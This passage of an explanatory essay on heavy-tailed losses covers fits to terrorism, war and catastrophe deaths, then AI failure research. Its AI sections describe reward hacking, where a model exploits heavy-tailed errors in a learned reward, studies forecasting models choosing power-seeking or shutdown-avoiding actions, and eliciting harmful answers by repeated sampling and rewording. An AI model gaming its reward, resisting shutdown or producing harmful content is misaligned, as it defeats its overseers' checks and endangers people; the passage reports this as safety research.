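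Even the widest range in the last row is too narrow, because it covers only the error in α. Eight billion deaths is more than a million times the toll of the worst attack on record. Most recorded attacks used guns, explosives or other conventional weapons, which could not kill that many people. An attack that large would need some other means, such as an engineered pathogen, and the fitted curve gives almost no information about how likely that is.

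### Several tail models at once

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tried to account for more of the uncertainty. They used a larger database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, and removed the September 11 attack so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. From the remaining attacks they drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and fitted a tail to each. For each fit they then calculated

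1 − F^(n_tail + 1),

where n_tail is the number of attacks in the tail and F is the fitted probability that one of them kills fewer than 2,749 people. The extra 1 restores the removed attack to the count. The result is the probability of at least one attack the size of September 11. Its average over the 10,000 samples is the estimate, and its spread gives a confidence interval.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
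|---|---|---|
| Power law, x_min fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, x_min estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard summarise these results as 11–35%, but that range covers only the central estimates. The intervals together run from 6% to 67%. But all four models put the chance well above zero, so the size of the September 11 attack is no reason to think it was a dragon king. The models agree fairly well because they extrapolate only a short way beyond the other attacks. The next-largest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people, so September 11 was less than six times as large.

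They call the result highly robust, but it depends on how one groups the attacks. When they fitted each type of weapon separately and combined the results, the estimate rose to 56%, with an interval of 34–84%. Attacks in which attacker and target came from different countries make up only 12% of the database, but their tail is much heavier (α̂ = 1.93), and fitting them alone gives a 48% chance. Among sufficiently large events, nearly all come from the group with the heaviest tail, however small its share of events overall, and a single curve fitted to pooled data can miss this.

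In tests on artificial samples of 100 or more events drawn from a power law, the method's estimates were off by a few per cent on average. These tests do not show how well the method performs on data that do not follow a power law.

Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012–2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the chance of another one the size of September 11 was 19% under the log-normal and 46% under the power law. Across models, the chance was 4–12% at 400 attacks a year and 64–94% at 10,000. The number of attacks therefore mattered at least as much as the shape of the tail, and it was hard to predict because it had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. The forecasts are also hard to check. At 2,000 attacks a year, the probability of a decade without such an attack is 81% under the log-normal and 54% under the power law, so a decade without one would favour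 the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1.

A published *Discussion* of the paper (2014) objects to predicting rare events from past history alone. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard reply that the worldwide distribution is smooth even though the circumstances of each attack are very different, and they take this as a sign that the frequency of smaller attacks can give accurate estimates for large ones. That is reasonable for an attack a few times larger than the others on record, as long as the causes of terrorism stay roughly the same, but it gives little support to estimates for attacks thousands of times larger.

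### Wars

The tail for wars is much heavier. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, which began 1.91 years apart on average. It measured severity in battle deaths, which exclude civilians. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with α̂ = 1.53 ± 0.07. The largest was the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. Clauset estimates a 43% chance of at least one war that large in a given century.

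This figure depends little on the power law. One war in 95 was that large, and a century at the historical rate brings about 52 wars, so simple counting gives a probability of 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42%. The fitted curve gives 37%. The curve is needed to estimate the chance of a war with a billion battle deaths, 60 times as many as in any war on record. It implies an even chance of such a war within about 1,300 years. Vasco Grilo's Effective Altruism Forum post *Can a war cause human extinction?* cites a similar estimate of 1,339 years, which Clauset published earlier. Moving α by one standard error changes the 1,300-year estimate to 580 or 3,000 years.

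All these figures assume that the process that produces wars has not changed since 1823. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average before 1940, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories in which the process stayed the same, and 62% of them contained a lull at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The lull could therefore be due to chance, although many scholars see it as a lasting trend towards peace. It would have to continue for about another hundred years to become statistically significant.

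This is weaker evidence for a constant risk than it may seem, because a test that needs more than 160 years to detect a halving in the rate of large wars will miss many real changes. Clauset accepts that a change may have occurred but argues that it cannot have been dramatic. In the comments on Grilo's post, Stephen Clare, who has made his own estimates of the risk of extreme wars, argues that the distribution has shifted toward larger wars. In his view, the Second World War was so large because global connections and new weapons had made larger wars possible, and weapons have since become more destructive. About a third of the data come from before 1900, so the data may understate how large a war could now become. Large wars can become less frequent while the largest possible war grows, and a single fitted curve cannot represent both changes.

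Some evidence about the tail comes from how wars grow. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. In civil wars, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or a hundredfold as to fall by the same factor. But the deadliest civil wars tended to de-escalate, which limited their final size. Wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. Simulations reproduced the largest wars of either kind only when they included escalation.

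Such evidence could justify extending the curve or bending it. But for wars between states, it consists of 97 year-to-year changes in 18 wars that were all far smaller than the Second World War. Anything that slows escalation only after tens of millions of deaths would not appear in these data.

### Catastrophes of every kind

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* pools wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and measures severity as a share of the world's population. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year. Above that level, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, so events that kill at least 10% should occur about 0.002 times a year. This is a power law with b ≈ 1 and α ≈ 2.

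At 0.002 a year, one would expect only one such event since 1500, so the record can hardly confirm the rate. The rule also fails for events that kill less than 1% of humanity. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1%, but the record shows 0.08. Missing records may explain part of the gap, since the number of known catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s.

The rule must fail at the other end too. Extended to the death of 100% of people, it gives a human extinction rate of 0.0002 a year, or 200 per million years. That rate cannot be checked against human history, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. But Steinhardt also reports that the fossil record shows about one extinction per species per million years. Humans may face dangers that other species did not, but a curve fitted to old famines and plagues is no evidence for a rate 200 times as high.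 The curve much more likely bends downwards somewhere between 10% and 100%.

### What happens near a ceiling

A pure power law does not cap deaths at the size of the population. With Clauset's estimate of b = 0.53, a war that kills at least 4 billion people has a 2^(−b), or 69%, chance of killing at least 8 billion. The power law gives the same chance that a war with at least 8 billion deaths reaches 16 billion, which is impossible in a world of 8 billion people. Grilo makes this objection using increases larger than a doubling, and concludes that power laws overstate the risk of extinction.

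The simplest correction is to discard everything above a ceiling H and rescale the rest:

P(X ≥ x) = (x^(−b) − H^(−b)) / (x_min^(−b) − H^(−b)).

With H at 8 billion, this reduces the probability of a war at least as large as the Second World War by only 4%. It reduces the probability of a billion deaths by a third and of 4 billion deaths by 69%. The probability of exactly 8 billion deaths falls to zero.

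Discarding those events is a choice, however. If an event above the ceiling represents a war that would have kept killing had there been more people, it should count as one that kills everyone. The probability of extinction is then the power law's total probability above 8 billion deaths, which is about 1 in 1,600 for each war in the tail. The same fit therefore gives a probability of either zero or about 1 in 1,600, depending on what is assumed to stop a war.

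Clare's original estimate was of the second kind. Grilo recounts that it used a power law by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which gives any one war a 3 in 10,000 chance of at least 8 billion battle deaths. Clare allowed for the possibility that wars have become less dangerous and put the chance of an extinction-level war at about 1% over 77 years.

Cirillo and Taleb's smooth transformation, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, falls between these two treatments. They use 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, include civilian deaths, and rescale each death toll to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion. If Y is the number of deaths, L the lower threshold and H the ceiling, they define

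Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

Z is almost equal to the rescaled death toll Y when Y is far below the ceiling H, but goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit, to Z and then convert the result back into deaths. They estimate ξ at 1.59, or b = 0.63. For conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, the resulting mean is 36.9 million deaths, and raising H to 9 billion increases it only to 40.4 million.

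The method puts a lot of probability near the ceiling. Z reaches H, the world population of 7.2 billion, when Y is about 63% of H. All the probability that the fitted curve for Z places above H therefore goes to death tolls between 63% and 100% of the world's population. With the published parameters, that probability is about 1 in 550 for each conflict above the threshold, although the worst conflict in the data killed 19% of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb show that ξ hardly changes when they remove or alter some of the death tolls, which addresses errors in the historical record but not the choice of formula.

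Grilo tried to estimate from the data where the tail bends, by fitting many types of distribution to combatant deaths per year as a share of the world's population, using the worst 10% of years from 1816 to 2014. The best-fitting power law and the best-fitting generalised Pareto distribution both followed the data closely. The power law gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction per year, while the generalised Pareto gave exactly zero because its upper limit was below 100% of the population.

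The worst 10% amounts to about 20 years, and at least 12 of them belong to the two world wars. An upper limit estimated from so few independent events deserves little confidence. Grilo's post also quotes Clauset's warning that chance variation in the largest events of a sample can make the tail seem to bend downwards even when the true distribution is a power law. The data do not show whether the power law fails at 100 million deaths or 7 billion.

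### Heavy tails that come from uncertainty

A forecast can have a heavy tail even when the events do not. Suppose that losses follow an exponential distribution with rate r, so that P(X ≥ x) = e^(−rx), but the forecaster doesn't know r. Suppose also that the forecaster's beliefs about r follow a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities, with density

θ^k · r^(k−1) · e^(−θr) / Γ(k),

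where k and θ are positive and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To predict the next loss, the forecaster averages e^(−rx) over all possible values of r:

P(X ≥ x) = (θ^k/Γ(k)) ∫ r^(k−1) · e^(−(θ+x)r) dr = (θ/(θ + x))^k = (1 + x/θ)^(−k).

The integral from zero to infinity equals Γ(k)/(θ + x)^k. The result is a generalised Pareto distribution with a power-law tail of index b = k. Very small values of r are unlikely, but they make enormous losses so much more probable that they account for most of the average when x is large.

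More data make this tail thinner. If the forecaster observes n losses that add up to S, the likelihood is r^n · e^(−rS). Multiplying it by the original density gives another gamma distribution, with k + n in place of k and θ + S in place of θ. The prediction becomes

P(X ≥ x) = (1 + x/(θ + S))^(−(k + n)).

Each observed loss raises the tail index by 1. The table uses starting values of k = 1 and θ = 1 and an assumed average observed loss of 1 unit.

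| Next loss | No losses observed | 10 observed | 100 observed | r known to be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 units | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| At least 30 units | 1 in 31 | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 260 billion | 1 in 11 trillion |

Data about ordinary losses only slowly reduce uncertainty about extreme ones. With no data, the forecast has an infinite mean. After 100 losses, uncertainty about r has little effect on the probability of a loss of 10 units, but it still makes a loss of 30 units about 40 times as probable as it would be if r were known.

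The losses in this example are thin-tailed, and no single loss would dominate a long record of them. The power law comes only from the forecaster's uncertainty about r. If the forecaster is wrong about r, the forecasts for all the losses are wrong in the same direction, so averaging over many losses does not cancel the error. But the same formula can also describe the losses themselves. If each accident has its own r, for example because each happens at a different plant, and those rates follow a gamma distribution, then the losses have a power-law tail. More data would then confirm the heavy tail instead of removing it.

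Data also help only while the system stays the same. If engineers replace it with a new design, the earlier losses may be little help in estimating the new r, and the forecast needs a heavy tail again, even if the old system's record was thin-tailed.

Uncertainty about an exponent has a similar effect. In the terrorism example, the expected number of attacks the size of September 11 is 0.27 at α = 2.4, but the average of the values at 2.2 and 2.6 is 0.45. Lowering the exponent adds more to the probability than raising it by the same amount removes. This helps explain why Clauset and Woodard's estimate rose from 30% to 35% when they let x_min vary. In 15% of their samples the tail began at 4 or 5 deaths, and the fitted tails in those samples were much heavier, with an average α of 2.21.

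Uncertainty about the type of distribution can matter even more. If a forecaster gives a probability w to a power law and 1 − w to a thinner-tailed model, then

P(X ≥ x) = w · P_power(X ≥ x) + (1 − w) · P_thin(X ≥ x).

For large enough events, the thin-tailed model's contribution to the combined forecast is negligible, so the forecast probability is about w times the power law's probability, where w is the weight on the power law. Moderate events do little to reduce w, because both models predict them about equally well.

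This is the main problem with Grilo's preferred estimate of extinction risk from war, which is 6.36 × 10^(−14) per year, or about once in 16 trillion years. It is the median across the 100 best-fitting distributions. Clare concedes in the comments that the earlier 1% was too high and should have allowed for other models, but thinks Grilo overcorrects and that a mean would be better than a median. Another reply, *Vasco, how do your estimates account for model uncertainty?*, argues that only about 4 billion species have ever existed, so even a record with no extinctions from conflict could not justify a probability much below 1 in 4 billion. That argument is weaker, because 1 in 4 billion is a probability per species and Grilo's figure is per year. The reply notes that also counting years would allow a figure of about 10^(−15), though it considers that a worse starting point.

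Grilo answers that a simple mean gives too much weight to outliers. Averaging the 33 best-fitting models gives about 10^(−13), and adding the next one raises the result by nearly eight orders of magnitude. Some models that fit the data closely even give an annual extinction risk of 15.7%, which is hard to believe after two centuries without an extinction. Equal weights are therefore a bad choice, but a median is no substitute for better weights because it ignores how high the higher estimates are. If the power law's estimate of 0.0122% a year has even a 1% chance of being right, the overall risk is at least 1.2 × 10^(−6) a year, about 19 million times Grilo's figure. Keeping the total as low as Grilo's would require giving the power law a weight of less than 1 in a billion, and the war data don't justify that much confidence that it is wrong.

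The same reasoning does not show that the risk is as high as 10^(−6), since the 1% was only an illustration and the power law's estimate depends on what happens near the ceiling. Grilo quotes Clauset as saying of such estimates that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". That seems fair for extinction, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the weights and the ceiling. It would be too harsh for an attack or a war a few times larger than the worst on record, because the plausible models still give estimates of the same order of magnitude for those events.

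## How often an AI model fails and how much harm a failure does

Most research on rare failures of AI models starts from the probability that a model produces a bad output, which is a measure of frequency, whereas forecasts of wars and terrorist attacks start from death counts, which measure severity. Frequency and severity are easy to confuse because AI researchers also use the terms "heavy tail", "power law" and "tail risk" for quantities that do not measure the size of a loss.

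### Scaling laws and unusual inputs

The best-known power laws in AI are scaling laws. A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. As *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) recounts, researchers have found that the logarithm of this loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The loss is then roughly proportional to C^(−s), where C is computing power and s is a small positive number. If s were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power would cut the loss by 11%. This formula relates loss to computing power and contains no events or probabilities, so we cannot infer the tail index b of any kind of harm from s.

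In research on self-driving cars, the "heavy tail" or "long tail" consists of unusual situations on the road. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagines a billion-mile test of a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, engineers will see each kind about ten times and may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, they will see only about 1% of them, and fixing all of those would raise the distance between surprises only to 1.01 million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly testing a car and fixing its failures may therefore never make it acceptably safe.

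The car has the same number of surprises in both cases. The tail describes how often each kind of situation occurs, and the example leaves out how much harm each surprise does. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that risk matters more than frequency, and defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent, even if it is common on the road. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which is common at roadworks. A failure like that could easily kill someone, while a car that meets something much stranger may simply stop.

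### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward

Another heavy tail can appear in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their judgments and score new answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. Each score U is the answer's true value V plus an error X, so the language model may learn to raise U by increasing X instead of V. To limit this, developers usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers.

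Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's answers score above t with probability F(t), and a new model raises that probability to c/t while leaving the relative probabilities of answers on each side of t unchanged. For large t, this raises the average score by at least about c. The KL divergence is approximately

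(c/t) · ln[(c/t)/F(t)].

If F(t) = e^(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the divergence stays close to c. If F(t) = t^(−3), the logarithm grows only like 2 ln t, and the divergence shrinks towards zero. For example, with c = 10, the divergence under the power law is 0.16 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1 million, while under the exponential it is about 10 at both. Under the power law, a model that gives one vastly overrated answer in 100,000 can therefore get a much higher average score with almost no divergence.

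In the title, "catastrophic" means that training raises the score without limit but leaves the answers no more valuable than the original model's. This need not cause a disaster. The paper also measures errors in units of reward, not harm, and a larger error isn't necessarily more harmful. Slightly overrated medical advice could kill someone, even though a meaningless string of characters with an enormous score may hurt no one.

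It is also unclear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two small open reward models gave to random text and to a chatbot's answers mostly looked roughly normally distributed, though one distribution was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

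But light tails are not enough to make training safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value can rise without limit as the penalty weakens, but this may not happen if the errors depend on the true value. They think real errors probably do depend on the true value, which could explain why earlier researchers found that too much optimisation against a reward model made answers worse.

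Later work has not settled how heavy the tails are in practice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also found that common open reward models usually look light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the scores to powers of up to 10. With the KL penalty, the model's answers first improved and then got much worse, according to a stronger reward model that stood in for the true value. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in probability more severely, the answers improved and then levelled off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, leave open how best to infer the tail of the errors from a sample, a problem that analysts of losses also face.

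### Forecasting the worst query

Research on rare outputs is closer to the study of accidents, because it estimates how often a model does something its developers want to prevent. Developers may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand queries and then release it to answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues developed a way to use a small test to forecast failures in large-scale use.

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. The elicitation probability, p, is the probability that a random answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 0.001 will almost certainly pass a test that draws one answer, but will produce the behaviour about once in 1,000 attempts. Measuring p is therefore useful even when every answer in the test was harmless.

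Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score is about −3.1 for p = 10^(−10), −1.9 for p = 0.001 and 0.4 for p = 0.5, and it has no upper limit as p approaches 1. Extreme value theory shows that the largest value in a big sample often follows a Gumbel distribution, one of three possible limiting forms. If the scores behave this way, the share of queries that reach a high score ψ falls exponentially:

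ln P(score ≥ ψ) ≈ A − Bψ,

where A and B are constants. The forecaster takes the ten highest scores in the test, plots the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each one, and fits a straight line. To find the score that one query in n should reach, the forecaster extends the line to the point where the share is 1/n. Converted back into a probability, the result is

−ln p(n) = e^(−A/B) · n^(−1/B).

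Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 10^(−9), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−6). This tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by two thirds. If that pattern continues, the worst query should have an elicitation probability of about 10^(−4) among 10,000 queries and 0.002 among 100,000. A behaviour that testers are unlikely to see could then appear regularly in use.

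This formula is also a power law, but like a scaling law it relates two quantities, here −ln p and n, and does not make anything heavy-tailed. The scores have an exponential tail, which is thin, and p cannot exceed 1.

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The models were two versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and their base models. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would write one specific sentence containing the information, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model's word probabilities.

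When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes tested, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues compared it with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error of each method in orders of magnitude.

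| Quantity forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal baseline also underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Ordinary queries make up most of the sample, so they determine the shape of the baseline's tail. Forecasts of extreme losses have the same problem when moderate losses dominate the fit. But the comparison is not evidence against log-normal losses, because the baseline fits a log-normal distribution to −ln p rather than to losses.

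The third row of the table measures the combined risk from many queries. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁, …, p_n and each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single query is especially dangerous. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data.

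The researchers also tested whether the method could forecast how often a model would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended tasks.

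All these forecasts assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary users over a short period, but much less so for attackers who change their approach after each refusal. The ten highest scores also vary by chance from one test to another. The largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and extending the line to billions of queries would take it much further beyond the data.

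### Repeated answers to the same query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how much a model's answers to a single query vary. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard test, without tricks to get around their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each at random, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for the safest of the five models and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the least safe.

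If a harmful answer has probability p, the chance of at least one in 10,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000, which is already 63% for p = 1 in 10,000, so the 74% does not mean that most answers were harmful. The single answers also involved no randomness, so the comparison changes both the number of attempts and the randomness.

Scoring errors could also inflate the increase, because another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear to get at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Their conclusion that one answer per query misses many rare failures is still sound, but the 74% figure depends on a very low false-alarm rate.

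Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so they used importance sampling. This method draws answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the alteration. If x₁, …, x_k are the sampled answers, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) · P_original(x_i)/P_altered(x_i),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Each harmful answer counts for less if the altered model was more likely to produce it than the original.

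Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give each harmful answer, so 1 in 10 of its answers is harmful. In 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.001, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

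In practice, the ratios vary from answer to answer, which makes the estimate less precise. The estimate is correct on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. In tests, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They then used the method on 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. Harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask for the same thing in different ways.

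Estimates that cover many queries are more useful. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and predicted this chance well for the other 70%. The test was probably easier than real use, since a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

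Their method could also improve the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who mostly relied on the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence because repeated sampling took too much compute. A model can word the same dangerous information in many ways, so that probability may be far lower than the probability that it gives a harmful answer in any wording.

### What a yes-or-no test leaves out

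Both studies class each output as harmful or not and don't measure severity, so an answer that leads to one minor injury counts the same as one that leads to a thousand deaths. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1, but the scores measure how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions, and the researchers reduced them to a yes or no. The actual harm depends on who reads the answer, what they do with it and whether anyone stops them.

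The term "tail risk" obscures the difference between how often a model fails and how much harm a failure does. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses it for the probability that an AI system does something catastrophic, meaning something that must never happen. The paper argues that sampling inputs and searching for bad ones both fail when such behaviour is extremely rare, and proposes estimating its probability from the model's internal structure. In one example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40).

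If some common cause activated all 20 features together once in a million inputs, the probability would be at least 10^(−6), 34 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate that assumes independence. A model's deliberate attempt to cause harm could be such a cause. The approach is also at an early stage, and the Alignment Research Center reports that the approach has not yet done better than importance sampling in its experiments.

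Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give only one point on the exceedance curve. If a catastrophe is defined as an event that kills at least 1,000 people, the estimate would give the probability that a single use causes one, but not how much rarer events with at least 10,000 deaths would be. Researchers could trace the curve by repeating the estimate for several thresholds, and the rate at which it fell would show how heavy the tail was. But they would need a test that could predict the consequences of an output, which is much harder than recognising a forbidden output.

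A system that fails less often can still cause much larger losses. Suppose system A fails once in 1,000 uses, and its losses are exponential with a mean of $100. System B fails once in a million uses, so a test that only counted failures would show it to be 1,000 times safer, but its losses follow a power law with x_min = $100 and b = 0.7. In a billion uses, A fails about a million times and, on average, has one loss above about $1,400. B fails about 1,000 times and, on average, has one loss above about $1.9 million.

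### How more failures lead to larger ones

As use grows, failures become more numerous and the worst of them tends to be more severe. Under a power law, the severity exceeded once on average in n events is x_min · n^(1/b), so multiplying the number of events by k multiplies this severity by k^(1/b). If b = 0.7, which is at the upper end of the range that Chen and Wang collected for cyber losses, four times as many events make this severity about 7 times as large (4^(1/0.7)). Under an exponential distribution with mean 1/r, the severity exceeded once on average is (ln n)/r. Four times as many events add (ln 4)/r, or about 1.4 times the mean, whatever the original number of events.

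In an example with invented numbers, an AI service answers a trillion queries a year and one answer in 10 million is harmful, which makes 100,000 harmful answers. One in 1,000 of those leads to a real loss, so there are 100 losses a year. The method of Jones and colleagues or that of Angell and colleagues could help estimate the number of harmful answers, but the share that leads to losses and the size of those losses have to come from other evidence. The table shows the loss that the service would exceed once a year on average under four distributions of loss size with the same median, about $27,000.

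| Distribution of losses | 100 losses a year | 400 losses a year | 10,000 losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $180,000 | $230,000 | $360,000 |
| Log-normal (σ = 1.4) | $700,000 | $1.4 million | $4.9 million |
| Power law (b = 1) | $1.3 million | $5.4 million | $135 million |
| Power law (b = 0.7) | $7.2 million | $52 million | $5.2 billion |

Going from 100 to 400 losses raises the largest loss by 30% under the exponential distribution, doubles it under the log-normal, and multiplies it by 4 or 7 under the power laws. The largest loss also grows slowly under the Weibull distribution. Zhang and colleagues note that the largest of n Weibull values grows as (ln n)^(1/θ), where the exponent θ sets how heavy the tail is. With θ = 0.5, going from 100 to 400 losses raises the largest by about 70%.

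These are averages over many possible years. If losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a given year exceeding the figure in the table is about 63%. The power-law figures assume that losses have no ceiling below those amounts, and that new losses come from the same distribution as old ones. If growth instead means that each faulty model reaches four times as many people, the number of events may stay the same while each one becomes about four times as large.

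The factor k depends on both growth in use and the trend in incidents per unit of use. If use grows eightfold while the failure rate halves, the number of failures still quadruples. At b = 0.7, the loss exceeded once a year would then be about seven times as large.

Under the same formula, prevention looks surprisingly effective against large losses. At b = 0.7, preventing 38% of failures halves the loss exceeded once a year, because 0.62^(1/0.7) is about 0.5. Under the exponential distribution, starting from 100 losses a year, halving that loss would require preventing 90% of failures.

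But this holds only if prevention stops severe failures as often as mild ones. Suppose developers prevent 90 of the 100 annual losses, but all 90 are among the smaller ones. The failure rate falls by 90%, but the largest losses are as common and as large as before. Tests are likely to find common failures first, so if the most harmful failures come from rare situations, fixing what the tests find will reduce the failure rate much more than it reduces the worst losses.

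## What records of AI and other digital losses show

Tests can estimate how often a model fails, but measuring how much harm the failures do requires records of actual losses. The main public records of AI incidents rate harm on a five-level scale instead of measuring it, so researchers cannot yet use them to test for a power law. Records of data breaches, online thefts and other digital losses include amounts. Nearly all of these datasets have heavy tails, but the exponents depend on the unit, the period and how the compilers found the events.

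### AI incident records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of harm involving AI systems. Members of the public and experts submit the reports, mostly from the press, and the database groups reports about the same event into one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the database also hosts taxonomies that researchers can use to label incidents. One of the two most prominent, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers harms such as injury, financial loss and human rights violations.

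The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to turn these reports into ratings. As Mylius (2025) describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model summarises each incident and lists the harms, then rates each harm in a separate step without seeing the commentary in the original reports. The ten categories include physical harm, financial loss, privacy and harm to democratic norms. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* adapts CSET's categories and sets the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), the tracker's export of 10 June 2026 contained 1,498 incidents. Each has 30 ratings, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm in every category.

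These ratings are ordinal, which means that a 4 is worse than a 3 by some unknown amount. The tail index depends on that amount. Suppose that each level contains a tenth as many incidents as the level below it, and that each step up means k times as much harm. Then

b = ln 10 / ln k.

The same ratings give b = 3.3 if k is 2, b = 1 if k is 10, and b = 0.5 if k is 100. The mean is finite in the first case and infinite in the other two.

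An analyst who knew the numerical boundaries between levels could treat the levels as bins and fit a curve to the counts. MIT has added quantifiable criteria to CSET's taxonomy, so this may be possible for categories such as deaths and money. But five bins are very few for testing a curve, and the top bin may cover a very wide range. On a related scale that MIT FutureTech used in a survey of experts, a catastrophic financial loss ranges from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion.

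The ratings are also rough. Mylius does not treat the same level as equally bad in different categories, so pooling the categories makes little sense. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from the one a human gave. If each level means ten times as much harm, an error of two levels misstates the harm by a factor of 100.

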